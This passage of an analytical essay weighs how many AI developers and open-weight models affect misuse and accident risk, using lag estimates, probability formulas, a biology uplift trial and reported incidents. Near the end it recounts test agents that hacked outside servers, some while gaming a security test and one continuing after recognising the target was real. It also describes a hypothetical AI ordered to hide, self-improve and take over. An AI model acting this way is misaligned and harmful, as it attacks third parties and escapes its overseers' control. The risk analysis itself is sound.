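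Clymer and colleagues call this path speculative and say AI may never cross the threshold. Their condition on computing power is also weak, because it is set at 100 times the amount used in a frontier training run, which almost no thief could afford. Theft would be most useful to a state that had plenty of chips but lagged in research.

Openly releasing a model's weights gives everyone the same access a thief would get by stealing them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), stresses that release is permanent. The developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and anyone with the weights can remove its safeguards.

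However, the largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on the Japanese site @IT that summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, calls running the model locally unrealistic. Most users rent it from a company that hosts it. They then don't need their own chips, but the host could in principle monitor their use, as the developer of a closed model can. A state or a large criminal group could avoid this monitoring by running its own copy.

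### How far behind the followers are

Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the index's recalculations from resampled benchmark scores. This test is lenient, and the lag grows to six months if the open-weight model's central score has to be higher.

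The average gap was 8 points on the index (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. Closed developers also sometimes don't release their most capable models, so the index cannot include these models.

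AISI tested the hacking ability of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on long attacks in simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it ran few of them.

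Other tests show fairly similar lags. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of a closed model from four months earlier, and its overall ability as similar to that of one from six months earlier. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on 291 hacking tasks and put the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

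It is harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure fell, but Epoch's rose slightly from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend on a popular index from the firm Artificial Analysis and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout.

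*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the lag on that day was 93 days, measured on a related index from the same firm. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Such figures depend heavily on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

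A single strong release can make the lag seem to vanish. When Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A later joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi guessed that it was about six months behind overall, and at least four. In this view, the lag had shrunk in months, but "the months are denser now", so the gap in ability may not have shrunk.

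AISI had warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview made in April 2026. By late September, Fasano and colleagues reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could also build complete attacks by itself, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison because it sells closed models. But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's independent analysis for Epoch, also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models and gives it a slightly longer lag.

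Tom's Hardware expects the lag of Chinese models to grow to up to nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. The nine-month forecast and Raschka's figure of 93 days, both from late 2026, are hard to reconcile, although they are based on indexes that weigh different skills. The evidence supports a lag of roughly three to seven months during 2026, with no clear trend.

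### What similar scores hide

A follower can match the leader on a benchmark and still be much less capable in practice. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the measured gap depends on the test. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
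| Building attacks on browser software (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

All three models score near the maximum on the first two tests, which leaves little room for a difference. The harder tests separate them clearly. Tuning to public benchmarks may explain part of the difference on the last test, which Z.ai could not have seen in advance, but it can't explain all of it, because GLM-5.2 also does badly on the public test of browser attacks. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on the non-public test.

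Small differences in reliability also compound over long tasks. If a task has 32 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes 52 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes only 19 per cent. A benchmark of single steps would show the two models three points apart. In AISI's simulated corporate attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

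Computing power affects what a model can do even after training. Lyptus measured how many hours an expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers let it generate ten million tokens (small units of text) instead of two million. Two actors with the same model weights may therefore have quite different capabilities if one has more computing power.

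Running costs are hardly an obstacle to a single attack. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens, its limit for one long simulated attack, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models they matched. A thousand such attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46,000, which a criminal group could pay. Running thousands of copies of a model day and night on AI research takes far more chips, so the leader keeps its advantage in that work even if a rival has an equally good model.

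For many purposes, though, including dangerous ones, open-weight models don't need to match the best closed models. RedMonk argues that what matters is whether a model is good enough for practical work. It thinks open-weight models had met its standard, the best closed models of November 2025, by April 2026, or July at the latest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, likewise judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

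Access to a model's weights is not enough to build the next one, because the developer keeps the data, the lessons from failed experiments and the engineering knowledge behind large training runs. Many thousands of people can use an open-weight model that only a few companies know how to build, so wide use does not mean that many developers are near the frontier. Users also depend on those companies to keep releasing their models. Meta has moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2. If other companies do the same, users will keep the models they have downloaded but fall further behind with each closed release.

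## Misuse when many people hold a dangerous capability

Premise 2 is that the more people hold a dangerous capability, the more misuse there will be. The formula already used for careless developers puts numbers on it. With *N* independent holders, each with a yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The table shows what this gives if *p* is 1 in 10,000.

| Holders | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years | Median time to the first catastrophe |
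|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 693 years |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.9 years |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 8 months |

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) used this formula to estimate how long a civilisation survives once many of its members can end it. The median survival time is about 0.7/(*Np*) years. The risk depends only on the product of *N* and *p*, so if there were a thousand times as many holders, each would have to be a thousand times less likely to use the capability to keep the risk the same.

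Sotos also lets the number of holders grow. If ten people hold the capability at first and the number doubles every year, his growth formula cuts the median from 693 years to about nine, by which time almost 5,000 people hold it. A low risk today is therefore a poor guide to the risk later in a takeoff if the capability keeps spreading.

The length of a takeoff also matters, because the total risk depends on the number of holders multiplied by the years they hold the capability. But the extra years make a slow takeoff more dangerous only if the danger ends when the takeoff does, for example because far more capable AI makes defence easy. If the danger continues afterwards, a fast takeoff only makes it start sooner.

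### Who counts as a holder

Estimates of *N* vary widely. Sotos counted about 180,000 people who published at least five scientific papers about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of starting a plague that ended civilisation, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. For the median to reach 1,000 years, each person's yearly chance would have to be below about 1 in 260 million.

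But most of these people could not carry out such an attack. Sotos defines a holder as someone who has, or can get, everything the attack requires, including the means to deliver the weapon. By this definition, he counts only the leaders of the United States and Russia as able to end civilisation with nuclear weapons, even though bomb designs are fairly well known. He accepts that the number of people who engineer artificial organisms is far smaller than his figure of 180,000.

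*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) repeats the calculation for people who could pay for an attack. If it cost a billion dollars to hire the scientists and buy the equipment, 2,755 people and families could afford it, and the median survival time would be 251 years. The estimate therefore changes by a factor of 65 depending on whether knowledge or money limits who could carry out an attack.

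AI could let more people hold a dangerous capability by supplying what they lack. A model that explains what an expert knows could add many holders if people mainly lack knowledge, but it would add few if they mainly lack materials or money.

### The few who would destroy

Almost nobody wants to kill millions of people, but Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a large enough population will contain some who do, out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, or as part of an extortion plot. He calls those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even at high cost to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". They become dangerous when the means to do so spread widely enough that some of them have access.

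Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people might then each destroy a city. They would not need to coordinate, and none of them would need the power to end civilisation alone.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point reach a level that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable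 to be confident that it is false. The later comparison of many developers with one covers his proposed remedies, surveillance and global governance.

A more destructive attack can leave the world vulnerable even if it is harder to carry out. Bostrom compares two technologies that each require five semi-skilled people to work for a year. If the result is one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

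*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. People often warn that guns, germs, computer hacking and other tools let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but its author had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. This is a fair objection to claims about the present, but it is weaker against a forecast about a new technology, because there is no data on attacks that nobody has yet been able to carry out.

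The size of the residual also depends on the harm. Bostrom points out that malicious hackers already show many of the motives he describes, including extortion, ideology and curiosity, but that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon. The share of people who commit online fraud, for example, would therefore be the wrong value of *p* for a pandemic.

Bostrom and van der Merwe argue in *How vulnerable is the world?* that halving the residual would not halve the risk where one person can devastate civilisation alone. This is true if there are many would-be attackers. If ten would be expected to succeed each year, halving that number lowers the yearly risk only from 99.99 to 99.3 per cent. But if the expected number is 0.1, halving it nearly halves the risk, from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. Partial measures are therefore most useful while attackers with the necessary means are still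 rare.

### Unequal holders, shared mistakes and copycats

The formula assumes that all holders are equally likely to attack, but the total risk can be nearly the same when they are not. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 holders would never attack and the last has a 10 per cent chance of doing so each year. The average chance is still 1 in 10,000, and the yearly risk of an attack is 10 per cent instead of 9.5. The remedy is different, however, because keeping the capability from that one person would remove the whole risk.

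Who acquires the capability first also matters. If people who want to do harm seek it out, most of the danger may come from the first hundred users, and the next million may add little. A developer that screens its customers well can serve a very large number of them at low risk.

Uncertainty about *p* has a larger effect. If it applies to all holders at once, it lengthens a civilisation's expected survival. Sotos says that any spread around the average value of *p* shortens it, but that is correct only if the holders differ from one another. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an attack is impossible for everyone, and a 10 per cent chance that each holder has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. The average is again 1 in 10,000, but with 10,000 holders the yearly risk is 10 per cent instead of 63 per cent, and the total risk over ten years is still 10 per cent. Nobody knows *p* for an attack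 with advanced AI, so the high figures in the table depend on an assumption that may be wrong, though a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe would still be very large.

Holders also do not act independently. If 10,000 people rely on the same model and it makes the same mistake at a crucial step, all of them fail. But Bostrom expects that one attack would make others more likely by showing everyone that it can be done. This matters most for attacks that fail or do limited damage, because the formula does not count anything after the first catastrophe. A failed attack might also prompt governments to restrict the materials, which would lower *p* for everyone else.

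More holders can also mean more harm even when none of them is malicious. Bostrom calls this the "unilateralist's curse". If many well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, whether it is taken depends on the actor who judges it most favourably. If 100 laboratories each have an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous discovery is safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is 87 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the release of a dangerous open-weight model. If one developer misjudges the risk, a capability held by a few companies becomes available to anyone with the chips to run it.

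### What AI adds to existing risks

Some people could carry out an attack without AI, so AI adds only part of the total risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the additional risk that open-weight models bring compared with existing technology, closed models or some other reference point, and proposes six steps for assessing it.

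1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open-weight models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the models add to the risk in spite of those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In a typical case, researchers showed that a model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens but did not check whether the same information was already on the internet.

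In one of their own two examples, they judged that open-weight models added little to the danger of attackers automatically finding software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. In the other, sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. Image-editing software had existed for decades, but a specially adapted open-weight model lets someone without any skill make such images of a chosen person, and some of these models run on a phone.

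The judgement about software flaws was made in February 2024 on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. A new assessment is needed because open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 can reportedly build complete attacks by themselves. The method is still useful because it shows which assumption to check.

Marginal risk is easy to misread when capability spreads gradually. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, assessors who compare it with the last model will find a small marginal risk every time. But twelve releases that each raise *p* by 10 per cent would together more than triple it. A slow takeoff with many developers would bring a long series of such releases, so assessors should sometimes compare a new model with a world in which none of them had happened.

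The effect on *p* also depends on which part of an attack AI makes easier. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of making a workable plan, a 10 per cent chance of obtaining the materials and a 2 per cent chance of completing the laboratory work, which gives a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding at all three. A model that made planning certain to succeed would only double that overall chance, while one that raised the chance of success in the laboratory to 20 per cent would multiply it by ten.

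### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on whether AI helps with laboratory work comes from a randomised trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use.

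The main measure was how many participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference far from statistically significant. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of those without AI, but this difference fell just short of significance.

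However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but so few participants succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered participants or more than doubled their chance of success. AI users also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

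If the ratio of 1.4 applied directly to *p*, the yearly risk from 1,000 holders would rise from 9.5 to about 13 per cent, or to 23 per cent at the upper limit of 2.62. But a ratio for one laboratory task may not hold for a whole attack. The ratio for a whole attack could be larger if AI helped at several stages in a row, or smaller if something else, such as a lack of materials, stopped most attackers.

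The participants' experience suggests two reasons the models did not help more. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not recognise such errors. Both groups also rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual technique is easier to learn by watching. These reasons may not apply to a trained biologist, who can spot a wrong answer and already has the manual skills. A trial of novices is therefore weak evidence about people with some training, who are fewer but closer to having everything they need.

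The participants' work was easier than a real attack in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But the result understates what AI can do now, because the models date from mid-2025 and 40 per cent of the participants who had access to them never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The study is good evidence that models with strong scores on biology tests did not give novices a virologist's skills in 2025, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

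### A spying campaign with a closed model

Computer attacks need no laboratory, so AI can do more of the work itself. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret.

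A state could already conduct espionage without AI, so AI added risk mostly by saving labour. If a model does nine-tenths of the work, the same number of people can attack up to ten times as many targets, and groups that were too small to try before can run a campaign. This kind of proliferation was visible earlier than the kind in which AI teaches novices to do something new.

The group used a closed model, which shows that keeping weights secret does not prevent misuse. But the developer could detect the activity, close the accounts and warn the victims. The developer would not have seen the activity if the group had run an equally capable open-weight model on its own machines.

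### Do safeguards on open-weight models last?

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can undo this by fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own examples). Kapoor and colleagues point out that a closed model has a similar weakness if its developer lets customers fine-tune it, though the developer can withdraw that option.

A safeguard might last longer if the model never learned the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did no worse on unrelated tasks and resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times more than earlier safeguards could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt, so filtering gives little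 protection against someone who already has the right documents.

These models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from related science. Filtering seems to suit biology better than hacking, because the skill of finding flaws in software is hard to separate from the skill of writing it.

A lasting safeguard would protect the public only if every developer of a sufficiently capable open-weight model used it. If each of ten developers had a 10 per cent chance of leaving it out, there would be a 65 per cent chance of at least one unprotected model, and attackers would choose that one. Falling training costs could also let attackers with the necessary skill and data train their own models. Kembery calculates that if costs fall a thousandfold in five years, as projected, matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as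 much as a family car by 2029.

### Frequent harms and single catastrophes

Misuse that harms a few people at a time grows roughly in proportion to the number of users. If ten million people use a model and 1 in 10,000 commits fraud with it each year, there will be about 1,000 fraudsters. The total changes little from year to year, so police, banks and insurers can measure it and respond. The marginal harm may be small where a defence works whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of email filters, which can catch fraudulent messages from either.

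A catastrophe that one person could cause follows a different pattern from fraud. If 10,000 people hold the capability and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it to attack in a given year, the expected number of attacks is one a year, but there is still a 37 per cent chance of a year with none. Several years could pass without an attack even when the danger is great, and the first evidence of the danger may be the catastrophe itself. A response afterwards also cannot make up for the harm, though it often can with fraud.

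Premise 2 is therefore well supported for fraud and similar crimes, where more users almost certainly mean more victims. For catastrophic misuse, it depends on how many people have everything else the attack requires, and the laboratory trial suggests that AI had not greatly increased that number in 2025. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect this to change. They think that if governments intervene little, developers will openly release highly capable models, which would drastically increase the danger from malicious actors, for instance by helping them develop biological weapons. They rate the risk of misuse as high in that scenario and low if the US government centralises development, but they think centralisation would carry high risks of loss of control, war and authoritarian rule.

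Most of the people who could misuse AI are users, and their number depends more on who gets access than on how many developers there are. If a single leading developer sold its model to a billion people, a billion people could try to misuse it, although the developer could monitor them and cut them off. Ten developers that kept their models closed and screened their customers might enable less misuse than one that published its weights. Having more developers makes misuse more likely mainly because each one might leak its model, screen customers poorly or release its weights.

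## Careless developers and unsafe systems

A developer can cause a catastrophe without wanting to harm anybody, by releasing or continuing to train a system that it wrongly believes is safe. Premise 3 is that this becomes more likely as the number of developers grows, because more of them will be careless. But the risk would grow even if all of them were equally careful.

### The most optimistic developer decides

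Even equally careful developers are subject to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning actors decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Australia's wild rabbits. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one to do it, a landowner who thought in 1859 that a few rabbits would do little harm.

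In their model, a step has a true value *V*, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each of *N* actors estimates *V* with a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and acts if the estimate is positive. The chance that at least one of them takes a harmful step is

1 − Φ(−*V*)ᴺ,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations. If *V* is −1, each actor has an 84 per cent chance of correctly holding back. The table shows the chance that somebody acts, for this and other degrees of harm.

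| Harm, in standard deviations of error | One actor | Five actors | Ten actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| 2 | 2% | 11% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The curse is strong when the harm is small compared with the errors people make in judging it. Even among ten developers, there would almost never be one who took a step that looked terrible to nearly everyone. But specialists disagree enormously about the danger of advanced AI, so the harm from a very damaging step could still be only one standard deviation of those errors.

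The model assumes that errors are independent, which is too pessimistic if developers read the same research and run the same tests. If half the variance in their errors were common to all of them, the chance that at least one of ten developers acts wrongly would fall from 82 to 54 per cent. The model also assumes that nobody acts out of self-interest, which is too optimistic for companies that earn money by releasing AI models. If the prospect of profit added half a standard deviation to every estimate, the chance that a single developer acts wrongly would rise from 16 to 31 per cent, and the chance that at least one of five does would rise from 58 to 84 per cent.

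Actors who know about the curse can allow for it by requiring a higher estimated benefit before they proceed. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for actors who can't communicate, assuming harmful and beneficial steps are equally common. With four actors, it is about one standard deviation. In the example where *V* is −1, this threshold cuts the chance of a harmful step from 50 to 9 per cent.

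The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adds that an actor's choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' restraint suggests they saw something wrong with the step. But if everyone held back for this reason, their restraint would reveal nothing about what they had seen. Without communicating, each actor does best to act on a favourable judgement only some of the time. If there are 15 actors who each judge correctly 75 per cent of the time, and a wrong step is as bad as a missed opportunity, an actor who favours the step should take it with a probability of about 15 per cent. By the post's formulas, someone would still take a harmful step 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone followed their own judgement.

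A single actor would take the harmful step 25 per cent of the time, but 15 actors bound by a majority vote would take it only about 2 per cent of the time. Adding developers is therefore dangerous only if each can act alone, and would lead to fewer mistakes if they decided together. American scientists set a precedent in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year had settled on guidelines. But a vote among AI developers would also have to bind every newcomer, because one that ignored it could still act alone.

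*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not justify so much suspicion of people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed, and that Bostrom and colleagues' own principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. But they suggest people may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection is also weaker for AI, because the benefits of past dissent don't show that a step is worth taking if one mistake might be irreversible.

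### Safe systems among unsafe ones

If somebody releases an unsafe system, other developers' safe systems have to compete with it and perhaps defend people against it. The reader who commented on Christiano's arguments considered this a reason a slow takeoff would be worse. How serious this problem is depends on whether safety is a one-time burden or a continuing one.

A developer may recover from a single two-month delay to a safe system, but a permanent loss of performance compounds. Suppose AI systems reinvest what they earn, and unsafe ones double their resources every year while safe ones grow by 90 per cent. If both start with equal resources, the safe systems' share falls to 48 per cent after 18 months and 37 per cent after ten years. The same safety tax therefore reduces their share more in a longer takeoff. But being first or more numerous can matter more than a moderate tax. Safe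 systems that start with 90 per cent of all resources still have 84 per cent after ten years.

These shares are a poor guide to the danger from a system that could do great damage with few resources, where the outcome depends on how well defence works. A safe AI might also lack the authority to intervene. Its developer could have built it to respect people's independence, so that it would help its users without stopping anyone from creating a dangerous rival. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the support that governments and chip suppliers could give safe systems by denying unsafe ones money and hardware.

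### Many owners of obedient systems

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) argues that a world of many AIs would be dangerous even if every one of them did what its owner wanted. He expects the first human-level AIs to follow orders rather than serve humanity as a whole, because obedience is probably easier to build and because the people in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's.

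The first owner could in principle prevent others from building such systems, which is called a "pivotal act". Herd thinks this is unlikely in a slow takeoff. The owner's AI would not yet be strong enough to do it cleanly, so the owner would have to sabotage existing projects and then monitor the world for new ones. The attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war, and the owner might not dare to make it. The number of owners would then keep growing until one of them ordered an AI to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd thinks the first to strike would probably win, and compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with ever more players. Even an owner that didn't want to rule would have a reason to strike if it feared another was about to.

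One commenter found a contradiction in this, because stopping everyone else can't be too hard if the first attack wins. Someone replied that an attack can succeed and still be difficult and bloody. Owners might put it off until it had become even more destructive, and the one who finally acted might be the worst of them. This answers the objection but leaves open whether attackers have such an advantage. Another commenter doubted that they do, except perhaps in biology.

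Another reply was that every owner would have superhuman advice. If a struggle for supremacy would obviously end in disaster, the AIs could warn their owners and might find a cooperative alternative. That would help only if the owners listened and could trust their rivals to do the same. After the discussion, Herd still thought people could survive for a time with a handful of such AIs under a few governments, but not indefinitely. He hoped the first owners would recognise the danger, agree on a global moratorium and share the benefits of their systems widely.

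Herd's argument matters when comparing slow and fast takeoffs because better safety research doesn't address it. Extra years of study might make each developer less likely to lose control of an AI, but they would not change what the AI's owner orders it to do.

### Accidents at the leading companies

The accidents that became public in 2026 mostly involved the leading developers. People who worry about careless developers usually have latecomers in mind instead, because a company that is behind has more reason to cut corners.

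In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached an environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, a user's account at another service, and some of OpenAI's own internal systems.

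OpenAI concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents had been looking for ways to cheat on a very difficult security test. Their training had rewarded some earlier attempts to get round restrictions, which may have made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI had also run its internal tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. Staff had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. After an alert on 27 June, according to Axios, the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test.

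OpenAI estimates that the kind of monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In later trials, ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software made a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test. Some effective precautions were therefore available and probably easy to adopt, but the company had not used them in the original test. Repairing the damage was more burdensome, since OpenAI delayed research and held back its largest planned training run.

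OpenAI asked two outside organisations, the AI evaluator METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and spent days trying to make the test accept their cheating. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the warnings in May and June and the agents' most serious intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, on 19 July.

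OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six of these runs, Claude models entered the real systems of three outside organisations, one of them a security company. In the most serious case, the model obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

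Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That explanation fits the behaviour of the oldest of the three models less well, because it continued its attack after recognising in its written reasoning that the system was real. The newest model stopped. Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison, and that even the newest model went further than it should have.

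Meta has also reported that its models broke into real systems during testing, according to Axios. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaving agents across all major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and it wants independent researchers to investigate the worst ones or at least review the companies' findings.

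OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their agents, so these incidents were not the kind of loss of control that premise 3 predicts. But they show that the number of developers is a poor measure of the risk of an accident. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500, a rate that a small testing programme would not notice. The leading companies run the most capable agents very often, so one large developer may create more opportunities for an accident than several small ones.

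### Safety practice among the followers

The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety think tank, publishes the most direct comparison of developers. Its reviewers grade companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and preparation for existential threats. The table compares the scores in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) with the summer 2026 scores reported in eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. A score of 2.66 earns a C+, and 0.65 earns an F.

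| Developer | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
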